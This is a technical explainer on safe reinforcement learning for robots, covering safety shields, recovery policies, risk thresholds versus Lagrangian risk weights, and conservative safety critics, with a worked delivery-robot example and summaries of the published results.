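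Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a real surgical robot that had to steer round obstacles using camera images. Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on the real robot. When violations are rare, a few more can change this score greatly. A method with 100 successes scores 101 if it has no violations and about 25 if it has three. They tuned the threshold and the discount factor for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods, including a version of SQRL. This may have favoured Recovery RL.

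The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 depending on the task, so a designer cannot simply carry one over to a new task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In a simulated task where the robot had to pull a block out from among others, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but the robot could not escape it, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the real robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had missed them all. A better recovery policy would help only in the first case. The researchers suggest that a robot that can detect danger but not escape it could call a human supervisor.

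### Comparing with the safest action

An absolute threshold such as 0.05 works only if some action can meet it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available. Their shield, a mask computed from a model of the environment, allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta\, q(s,a)\le \min_{a'} q(s,a'),$$

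where $q$ is the violation probability and $\delta$ is a number from 0 to 1. (This $\delta$ is a strictness setting, not the limit in a chance constraint.) With $\delta=1$, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing. With $\delta=0.5$, it allows any action with at most twice the risk of the safest one.

Absolute and relative rules can disagree in both directions. Suppose the risks of the three routes across the ravine change with the weather.

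| Weather | Bridge | Path | Detour | Risk at most 0.05 | At most twice the safest | Within 0.05 of the safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Path, detour | Detour | Path, detour |
| Storm | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 | None | Path, detour | Path, detour |
| Dry | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | All | Detour | All |

In the storm, the absolute threshold leaves the robot with no route, while both relative rules let it take a path with a 12% chance of a fall. Staying at home might be better, but a relative rule compares it with the routes only if it is one of the actions. On the dry day, the ratio rule blocks a bridge with a risk of only 0.004 because the detour is safer. If the safest action has zero risk, the ratio rule blocks every action with nonzero risk, unless $\delta=0$.

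A ratio of safety probabilities behaves differently from a ratio of risks. The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* describes a shield that allows an action if its chance of staying safe is at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the best available chance. In its example, $\lambda=0.6$ and the best chance is 0.75, so the shield allows actions with a chance as low as 0.45. An absolute threshold of 0.6 would allow only actions with a chance of at least 0.6. This relative rule is never stricter than an absolute threshold with the same value. On the dry day, with $\lambda=0.95$, it would allow all three routes.

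The table's last column limits the difference in risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) applies such a limit to learned estimates, but compares the proposed action with a backup policy instead of with the safest action. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a set amount, the backup policy takes over. The learner treats this as the end of the run and receives a penalty of 1, so it learns to avoid interventions and can later run without them.

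Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy's discounted violation probability is at most that of the backup policy plus an error $\varepsilon$, which measures how far training falls short of the best policy for the modified problem. The backup policy has to be safe only from the starting state. If the best policy for the original problem would trigger an intervention with probability $P$, the learned policy's return may be lower than that policy's by up to $2P/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and each percentage point of $P$ can reduce the return by up to 2.

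### Shields in practice

Jansen and colleagues first learn how the other moving things in an environment behave, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man. They then use model checking, which computes exact probabilities from a complete model. They calculate each action's risk over the next ten steps, assuming that the agent makes the safest possible choices after that action. A series of allowed but poor choices can therefore still have a high violation probability. A stricter shield could assume the worst later choices, but it might leave the agent with no allowed actions. If the agent stops making progress, the designer can temporarily lower $\delta$ to allow more actions.

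In the smallest Pac-Man maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. In a maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), the agent does not need the transition probabilities in advance. It is given only which transitions are possible, and estimates their probabilities as it trains. The shield combines the two kinds of threshold. It allows every action with an estimated risk of at most 0.05 and, if there are none, every action whose estimated risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. In the storm, it would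 allow only the detour.

The shield relied mostly on the fallback for the first 1,000 runs, when the agent had so little data that nearly every action looked unsafe. After one or two updates, the absolute threshold was enough most of the time in four of the five test environments. The fifth task, avoiding another aircraft that moved at random, took much more data to learn.

A strict shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all the actions. This helps it learn, but the threshold does not apply to those steps.

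The number of steps the shield looked ahead mattered as much as the threshold. In one environment, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long, with the threshold fixed at 0.05. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road and had a violation in 40.1% of runs. When the shield looked ahead 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no violations, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

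### SEVI and other recent fallbacks

In *SEVI*, a real robot arm learns to plug in a USB connector. For this task, a recovery policy takes over if the proposed action's estimated risk reaches 0.65 or a measure of the critic's epistemic uncertainty about the action reaches 0.45.

The recovery policy learns only before the task, unlike in Recovery RL, because trial and error close to a failure could damage the robot. It learns from 200 recordings in which a person steers the arm from a near-failure back to safety. The training rewards it for actions with a low estimated risk and keeps its actions close to the person's.

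The test compared several rules, each over three training sessions of three hours.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56 | 71% |
| High risk, with a critic like SQRL's | 35 | 68% |
| High risk, with SEVI's critic | 32 | 66% |
| High risk or high uncertainty, with SEVI's critic | 15 | 83% |

A risk threshold alone prevented about 40% of the unsafe events but did not improve the success rate. Adding the uncertainty threshold halved the remaining events, from 32 to 15, and gave the highest success rate. Three sessions per rule is a small sample, but this difference is large compared with the standard deviation between sessions, which was 4 or 5. The exact thresholds seem to matter less, since moving both by 20% changed the success rate on this task by less than 5%. However, 15 unsafe events in three hours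 is a lot for a robot working near people, and *SEVI* offers no formal guarantee.

Other recent systems try to change the robot's action as little as possible before resorting to a fallback. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a filter searches for the critic-approved action closest to the one the task policy proposed, and uses a learned fallback policy only if the search fails. The same filter runs during training and deployment, so the task policy learns to avoid needless corrections.

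When no action meets the safety condition, *FAITH* (2026) prefers the action that does less harm, which may not be the one with the lowest violation probability. For a robot, a 90% chance of a gentle bump is probably better than an 80% chance of a hard fall.

### The jump at the threshold

With a threshold, a small change in estimated risk can switch the agent to a different action. Suppose the delivery robot's threshold is 0.05 and its estimate for the path rises from 0.049 to 0.051. The robot switches to the detour and loses 3 units of return, although the estimate rose by only 0.002, which may be well within the critic's error. If the estimate keeps crossing the threshold during a run, the robot can switch back and forth. *SEVI* reports such switching between the task and recovery policies near failures early in training, and says it became less frequent as the task policy improved.

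Letting the limit depend on the current risk can soften the jump. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) limits how much an action may raise the estimated risk. When the current risk is well below a tolerance of 0.2, the robot may take actions that raise it, but the allowed increase shrinks as the risk nears the tolerance. Above the tolerance, every action must lower the risk.

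Chen and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick fruit without hitting a moving obstacle. Their method averaged 0.24 collisions per run, compared with 0.88 and 1.74 for two earlier safe methods and 3.6 for a learner with no safety constraint. Its success rate was 62%, above the 56% and 42% of the earlier safe methods but below the unconstrained learner's 86%. In a simulation of the same task, it had far fewer violations than Recovery RL but a lower return (−306 compared with −160).

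*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses a more recent filter for a robot hand that turns objects. The critic scores the safety of both the proposed action and the fallback action, and the proposed action passes if its score is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the fallback's. If the fallback scores 0.8 and $\beta=0.9$, the proposed action needs at least 0.72. If it scores lower, the filter tries actions between the two until one passes, so a small shortfall can lead to a small correction. A larger $\beta$ makes the filter intervene earlier.

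*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) removes the cut-off. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose again that the delivery robot's policy takes the bridge, the path and the detour with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The new probabilities are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, and the robot's overall risk of a fall drops only from 0.079 to 0.078. The method has no jump, but it hardly changes the policy unless an action is very dangerous. It also normally accounts for the risk of only the next action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends it to options, which are choices that last for several steps.

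An agent with a hard threshold also ignores differences in risk below it. Suppose one route has a return of 7 and a risk of 0.04, and another has a return of 6.9 and a risk of 0.001. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot takes the first, accepting 40 times the risk for an extra 0.1 of return. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would correct this choice, but the robot would then have to refuse a route with a risk of 0.035 and a return of 20.

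## How does an agent choose by weighing risk against reward?

An agent can subtract a penalty for risk from the reward instead of ruling out every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, did this for problems where a run ends if it reaches an error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant. They define risk as the probability that a run ends in an error state. They keep it separate from the return because a plant's return is its yield, and they thought it inappropriate to count an explosion that could kill people as lost yield.

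Their score for a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ is

$$V_\xi^\pi(s)=\xi V^\pi(s)-\rho^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the average return, $\rho^\pi$ is the risk and $\xi$ is a weight on the return. With $\xi=0$ the agent only minimises risk, and the return counts for more as $\xi$ grows. The designer sets a limit on the risk, and the algorithm looks for the largest $\xi$ that respects it:

1. The agent keeps two estimates for each state and action, one of the return and one of the risk. After each step it updates both, assuming that it will next take the action with the best combined score.
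2. It starts with $\xi=0$ and trains until its policy is stable. If even this policy exceeds the limit, the limit is probably out of reach.
3. It raises $\xi$ a little and trains further, starting from the estimates it already has.
4. It stops when the risk passes the limit, and keeps the best policy that met it.

Suppose the delivery robot's risk limit is 0.05. The robot takes the detour at first, switches to the path when $\xi$ passes 0.01, and switches to the bridge when $\xi$ passes 0.02. The bridge's risk of 0.10 exceeds the limit, so the algorithm stops and keeps the path.

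### The feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki's main test was a simulated tank that collects a random inflow and feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 time steps, the agent chose one of 21 outflow rates. The column works best at a rate of 0.8, so the reward was minus the squared deviation from 0.8. A violation occurred if the tank level left the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

An agent that always chose 0.8 would get the best possible return in every run, even in runs where the tank overflowed. Its return would have no variance, so a method that measures risk by variance in the return would assign this policy zero risk. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier method that guards against poor returns, and changing its caution setting did not affect the result.

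They also compared their algorithm with a 2002 method that calculates a schedule of outflows in advance. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal rate, where lower is better.

| Controller | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 method, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Geibel and Wysotzki, reacting to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Geibel and Wysotzki, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

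The learned controller did best under both limits when it could react to the tank level. When it had to follow a fixed schedule, like the 2002 method, it beat that method under the looser limit and lost to it under the stricter one. Much of its advantage therefore came from feedback rather than from how it weighed risk. The learning method can be used more widely, because the 2002 method relies on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. In a harder version that also limited chemical concentrations, the lowest risk the agent reached was 0.062, so it could not have met a limit of 0.05.

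### The risk weight as a penalty

Dividing Geibel and Wysotzki's score by $\xi$ doesn't change which policy is best. With $w=1/\xi$, the score becomes

$$V^\pi(s)-w\,\rho^\pi(s),$$

where $w$ is the risk weight. A penalty of $w$ for each violation has the same effect. If the first violation ends the run, the penalty lowers the average return by $w$ times the violation probability. (With discounting, this holds only if the return and the risk have the same discount factor.)

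The delivery robot's scores are $10-0.10w$ for the bridge, $7-0.04w$ for the path and $4-0.01w$ for the detour. The bridge and the path tie at $w=50$, and the path and the detour tie at $w=100$. The robot therefore takes the bridge when $w$ is below 50, the path when $w$ is between 50 and 100, and the detour when $w$ is above 100.

A risk weight also takes account of differences that a threshold ignores. A robot with $w=60$ chooses a route with a return of 6.9 and a risk of 0.001 over one with a return of 7 and a risk of 0.04, because the first scores 6.84 and the second 4.6. It would also accept the route with a return of 20 and a risk of 0.035, which a threshold of 0.03 rules out. If the estimated risk of the path rises from 0.049 to 0.051, its score falls by only 0.12, so the robot changes route only if another was already almost as good.

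Weighting risk also helps when every route is dangerous. In the storm, the risks are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.08, and with $w=60$ all three scores are negative. If the robot can stay at home, it will, because no return and no risk give a score of 0. But because the weight is fixed, the robot would cross the bridge in the storm, with a 40% chance of a fall, if the bridge's return rose to 30.

### Adjusting the weight during training

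Since a designer usually can't tell in advance which weight will produce an acceptable risk, the Lagrangian method finds the weight during training. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average return, $q(\pi)$ its violation probability and $\delta$ the limit. The method looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(q(\pi)-\delta\big).$$

Here $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the risk weight. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\delta$ is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under a penalty of $\lambda$. The program trains the policy for a while, measures its violation rate $\hat q_k$, and updates the weight with a step size $\eta$:

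$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat q_k-\delta)\}.$$

The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The same update works when the limit is on another quantity, such as the average cost or the CVaR.

Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 0.05, the step size is 100 and the weight starts at 0. The robot takes the bridge, whose risk of 0.10 exceeds the limit by 0.05, so each update adds 5 to the weight. Once the weight reaches about 50, the robot switches to the path. The path's risk of 0.04 is below the limit by 0.01, so each update subtracts 1, and after five updates the robot returns to the bridge. This cycle repeats forever. The robot uses the bridge for one update in six, and its risk averages exactly 0.05, but at any moment its policy has a risk of either 0.10 or 0.04. If training stops while the robot is using the bridge, the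 designer gets a robot with twice the permitted risk.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this cycle in a problem with one state and two actions. Usually the policy adapts faster than the weight, and then the weight converges but the policy keeps jumping between extremes. If the weight adapts faster instead, the policy converges, though slowly and with oscillations.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the oscillations also cause violations during training. The ordinary update sums past excesses, so it reacts late and then overshoots. They added one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, as in controllers for thermostats and motors. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and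 treats both earlier updates as special cases.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two older updates on simulated robots with a limit on average cost and found no clear winner. In four navigation tasks with a limit of 10, the ordinary update met the limit in all four and the newer one in only one. With a limit of 25, the ordinary update met it in one task and the newer one in three. Most of the excesses were small, but in one task the newer update ended with an average cost of 27 when the limit was 10. The test doesn't fully represent Stooke and colleagues' method, because Spoor and colleagues set the term for rising cost to zero.

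Geibel and Wysotzki conjectured that a separate weight for each state would give better policies. Newer methods train a neural network to supply such weights. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can make the oscillations worse, because changing the network to correct one state's weight also changes the weights of other states.

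### When are a weight and a limit equivalent?

Suppose the path's return falls from 7 to 5.5 and its risk stays at 0.04. The path now beats the bridge only if the weight is above 75, and beats the detour only if the weight is below 50. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the robot never takes the path. It takes the bridge if the weight is below about 67 and the detour if the weight is higher. With a risk threshold of 0.05 instead, the robot would still take the path, because the threshold rules out the bridge and the path earns more than the detour.

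A graph of return against risk shows why. Each risk weight is a straight line with slope $w$, and the best policy is the first one the line touches as it moves down from above. At the path's risk of 0.04, the line joining the detour and the bridge is at a return of 6. The path was above this line when its return was 7, so it was the best policy for some weights. Its return is now 5.5, which puts it below the line, so the best policy for any weight is the detour or the bridge.

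The robot can reach the point on the line by taking the bridge one time in three and the detour otherwise. Its average reward is then $10/3+8/3=6$, which is 0.5 more than the path's, and its average risk is $0.10/3+0.02/3=0.04$, the same as the path's.

The best policy for any given weight is also the best under a risk limit equal to its own risk. Any policy that earned more reward at the same or lower risk would have a higher score, but the best policy already has the highest score for that weight.

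Finding the weight that matches a given limit is harder. If the robot may randomise and the limit applies to its average risk, the right weight can only make the best policy score the same as others, as with the coin toss between the bridge and the path. Under a limit of 0.04, that weight is about 67, and a robot that maximises the score may still choose the bridge, with a risk of 0.10. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight is enough. It notes an exception for extremely strict or loose limits, where one of the two goals dominates. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) makes the same criticism, with an example in which the best policy must choose one action with probability 2/3. Both papers propose training methods designed to make the final policy converge, not only the average over training.

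If the robot isn't allowed to randomise, there may be no suitable weight. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable. With the path at 5.5 and a limit of 0.05, their algorithm would switch straight from the detour to the bridge, reject the bridge for exceeding the limit, and keep the detour. The robot would earn 4 instead of a possible 5.5. They acknowledge that their policies are generally suboptimal for this reason.

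A more complicated score doesn't help if the robot may randomise. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any score that improves when one average gets better and the others stay the same, the best policy is a mixture of no more deterministic policies than there are quantities to balance. With return and risk, that means at most two, such as the bridge and the detour. No such score would select the path at 5.5, because mixing those two is better.

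Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. An operator with a thousand deliveries may care only about the total number of falls. Someone riding along on one delivery would object to a one-in-three chance of crossing the bridge, and a threshold on each action protects that person. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that random choices are hard to explain or account for, for example in a self-driving car.

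### Multiplying the reward by the chance of safety

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, multiply the reward by a probability instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)\,Q^c(s,a)^k.$$

The paper formally defines $Q^c$ as the probability of a safe run. Its text introduces $Q^c$ as the probability of an unsafe run, but the formula only makes sense with the formal definition. Under that definition, an action certain to cause a violation gets no reward, and a perfectly safe action keeps its full reward.

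With $k=1$ the effect is usually too weak. In one of Mhamed and Gu's examples, a risky action earns 200 and causes a violation half the time, while a safe one earns 20. The scaled rewards are 100 and 20, so the agent still takes the risk. With $k=4$ they are 12.5 and 20, so it takes the safe action. If choosing a route counts as one action, the delivery robot with its original returns takes the bridge for $k$ up to 5, the path for $k$ from 6 to 18, and the detour for $k$ of 19 or more. The designer therefore has to tune $k$, much like a risk weight.

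Scaling can select options that no weight would. With the path at 5.5 and $k=10$, the scaled returns are 3.49 for the bridge, 3.66 for the path and 3.62 for the detour, so the robot takes the path. Doubling every reward doesn't change the choice under scaling, but it would halve a fixed penalty relative to the rewards.

The method needs non-negative rewards, since scaling a loss towards zero would make a dangerous action more attractive. Mhamed and Gu add a constant to the rewards if necessary, which can change the decision. For example, with $k=5$, the robot takes the bridge under the original returns but would take the path if every route earned 10 more.

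If every run violates the constraint, all the scaled rewards are zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. Mhamed and Gu therefore also subtract a cost from the reward for unsafe actions, which brings back a penalty with its own weight. On four tasks with a simulated ball, their method had lower costs during training than four earlier safe methods, with similar returns on most tasks and a much higher return on one.

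### Probabilistic logic shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* multiplies the policy's action probabilities instead of the reward. If $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$ is the probability that an action is safe, the new policy is

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

A short program of logical rules uses sensor readings to compute the probability that an action is safe. For example, a car's sensors may give a 0.8 chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule may assign a 0.9 chance of a crash to accelerating towards an obstacle. Accelerating is then safe with probability $1-0.8\times0.9=0.28$. If the car's policy accelerates half the time and every other action is safe, the shield reduces the chance of accelerating to 22%.

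The new policy is at least as safe as the old one at the next step. Its risk is lower by the variance of the actions' risks divided by the old policy's probability of safety, so the shield has little effect when all the risks are small. If the delivery robot picks its three routes with equal probability, its average risk is 0.050 and the variance is 0.0014, so the shield lowers the risk only to about 0.049.

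Multiplying by $1-q$ is almost the same as multiplying by $e^{-q}$ when $q$ is small. If a robot chose each route with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}}$, the shield would therefore act like a risk weight of about 1, but the delivery robot needs a weight of 50 before it prefers the path to the bridge.

*Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024), which extends these shields to several agents, notes that the shields occasionally allow unsafe actions, whereas a mask blocks them and limits exploration. Training can then reinforce an unsafe action that earns a high reward. The original method therefore adds a loss of $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)$ to the training, and the designer again has to choose its weight. Weights between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best.

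In tests on a star-collecting game, a version of Pac-Man and a car-racing game, the method caused about half as many violations as a learner without a shield and about a quarter fewer than one with a shield that blocks actions. Its returns were similar or slightly higher. Using the shield and the extra loss together was safer than using either alone.

In Pac-Man, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about a fifth. But the logic program grows so quickly with each added step that one evaluation took 0.01 seconds for one step and 27 seconds for four.

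### Probabilistic Option Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* extends the idea to longer spans without a larger logic program. The agent chooses among multi-step options, such as "drive north to the next intersection". The probability that an option $o$ is safe is the average, over the ways it may unfold, of the product of the safety probabilities of its $T$ steps:

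$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A critic learns this number from experience using the same kind of recursion as a safety critic, with the logic program supplying the value for each step. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the critic's estimate. An option always runs the same way once chosen, so the estimate doesn't depend on which options the agent picks later, and the critic can train in advance on data from any policy. But the estimate also leaves out what happens after the option ends, so driving to an intersection can count as safe even if every road out of it is dangerous.

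The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city laid out as a grid, where the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal. In half of the runs, pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The large map also had a military zone, and the smaller map had inertia, so that the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step. There were five other methods for comparison:

- a learner that chose single steps, without a shield
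- the same learner with a one-step logic shield
- a learner that chose options, without a shield
- the same option learner with a fixed penalty
- the same option learner with a Lagrangian weight

On the large map, the unshielded option learner and the Lagrangian learner were the only methods other than option shielding that consistently reached the goal. Option shielding also reached it, and when its critic learned during the task, it had 87% fewer violations than the option learner and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian learner. With a critic trained beforehand, it had almost none. On the map with inertia, every method learned to reach the goal.

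| Compared with, on the map with inertia | Fewer violations, critic trained during the task | Fewer violations, critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian weight | 80% | 99% |
| Fixed penalty | 79% | 99% |
| One-step logic shield | 75% | 98% |

The critic that learned during the task gives the fairer comparison, because the other methods had no earlier data to learn from.

The same tests show that penalty methods can be sensitive to their settings. On the large map, six penalties from 0.1 to 1 all gave a return of zero, although the same learner reached the goal without a penalty. The Lagrangian learner's results depended heavily on its step size. With a cost limit of 0.05, a step size of 0.02 gave a return of 0.60 and 773 violations over all of training. Raising the step size to 0.05 reduced violations to 339, but the return fell to 0.09.

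Option shielding had an easier task than the delivery robot. Its tests assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so a move into a pedestrian had a safety probability of exactly 0. Multiplying by 0 removes the move, as a mask would. With less reliable sensors, multiplying the steps' safety probabilities could make long options look too dangerous. If the agent estimates that each of 20 harmless steps is 99% safe, the option's estimated safety is only $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$.

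## What should an agent do when its risk estimate may be wrong?

Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions, each with a true violation probability of 0.08, and its risk threshold is 0.05. It should reject them all. If its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03, each action has a 16% chance of an estimate below 0.05, so the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.84^{20}$, or about 97%. The lowest of the 20 estimates is 0.024 on average, less than a third of the true risk.

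This is a selection effect. The estimates are right on average, but the threshold selects those that are too low. With a single action, or with 20 actions that all shared the same error, an unsafe action would pass in only 16% of cases. Adding a safe action doesn't solve the problem. If one action has a true risk of 0.02 and the other 19 have 0.08, about three unsafe actions pass on average, so nearly four in five of the actions that pass are unsafe. The agent then chooses among them by reward, and risky actions often have higher rewards.

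*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for whole policies. An agent that estimates the risk of many policies and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe will favour those whose risk it has underestimated. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes this from the problem of unfamiliar states. The robot may be familiar with the bridge and still choose the one crossing whose risk its model has underestimated.

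Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured a similar effect with estimates of reward instead of risk. At each step, their planner tried 256 variations on the plan of a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. It scored them with a model learned from comparisons, some labelled by people and others by a program, and gave the best-scoring ones more weight. Making the planner favour high scores more strongly cut the true return by up to 76%, although the model still agreed with 75% to 97% of the labels held out from its training. In a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, the imitating policy succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, but a planner that searched hard with a model trained on human labels succeeded in 0 of 20.

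Bakshi and Bose also prove a bound on how large such errors can be if they aren't independent, and it applies to risk estimates too. If the errors of 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03, the error of the chosen action can differ from the average error by up to $0.03\times\sqrt{19}$, or 0.13. The risk estimate for the action that the agent takes can therefore be inaccurate even when the estimates are accurate on average.

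### Conservative safety critics

One remedy is to train the critic to overestimate risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, start from the usual squared error between the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ and its target $y$, and add two terms:

$$\min_Q\;\kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

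The terms multiplied by $\kappa$ lower the estimates for actions in the recorded data and raise them for actions the current policy $\pi$ would take. If the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, the two terms cancel. If the policy favours an action the agent has rarely tried, the estimate for that action rises.

For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the change:

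$$Q(s,a)=y+\kappa\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose the delivery robot's policy takes the bridge, the path and the detour with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their shares of the data are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the targets equal the true risks and $\kappa=0.01$, the estimate for the bridge rises from 0.10 to 0.12. But the estimate for the path falls from 0.04 to 0.0375, and the one for the detour from 0.01 to 0.0025. The critic overestimates the policy's average risk (0.084 instead of 0.073), but not the risk of every action.

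The agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not it passes the threshold. This favors actions whose risk is underestimated. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of 100 estimates for equally risky actions would be about 0.075 too low on average, which is a large bias for the deliberate overestimate to offset.

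The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the highest acceptable failure probability per run and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.03$ and $\hat V=0.01$, the threshold is 0.0002. If $\hat V$ exceeds $\chi$, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The same critic supplies the risk term when the policy is trained with a Lagrangian weight.

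Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

$$\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $D$ is the largest policy change allowed in one update. $A$ is the largest difference in any state between the new policy's expected risk and the old one's, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of such differences. A larger overestimate or a smaller policy change tightens the bound.

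The bound can easily be too loose to use. With $\gamma=0.99$, $D=0.01$ and $A=0.01$, the last term is 14, although no probability can exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate risk by 0.14 on average to cancel that term. The designer cannot measure $\Delta$ without knowing the true risks, so the theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for limiting the risk in practice.

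The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including driving a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and learning to walk with a four-legged robot. With $\chi=0.03$, the method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier safe methods, and its rewards were similar or better. One earlier method, which measured epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among several critics, also ended up with almost no failures but took longer to get there.

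The agent still failed quite often early in training, even with $\chi=0$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors before it had seen enough data. Average failures fell below the limit after about 500 runs.

A more recent method adds caution in proportion to its model's uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports a test on a real race car. The car started with a policy trained on recorded data, and this training lowered the reward and raised the constraint cost wherever the learned model of the car was uncertain. The car then improved on this policy and satisfied its constraint throughout learning.

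### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the agent keep several theories of the world instead of a single estimate. Each theory gives probabilities for everything the agent may observe and for harm after each action. The agent starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with data to get a posterior probability. To decide whether to take an action, the agent looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

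Suppose the delivery robot arrives at an unfamiliar bridge and considers four theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior as a share of the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planks are dry | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| The planks are damp | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| A plank is cracked | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| The ropes are rotten | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Averaging the harm probabilities, weighted by the posteriors, gives 0.076. A robot with a threshold of 0.05 would stay off the bridge.

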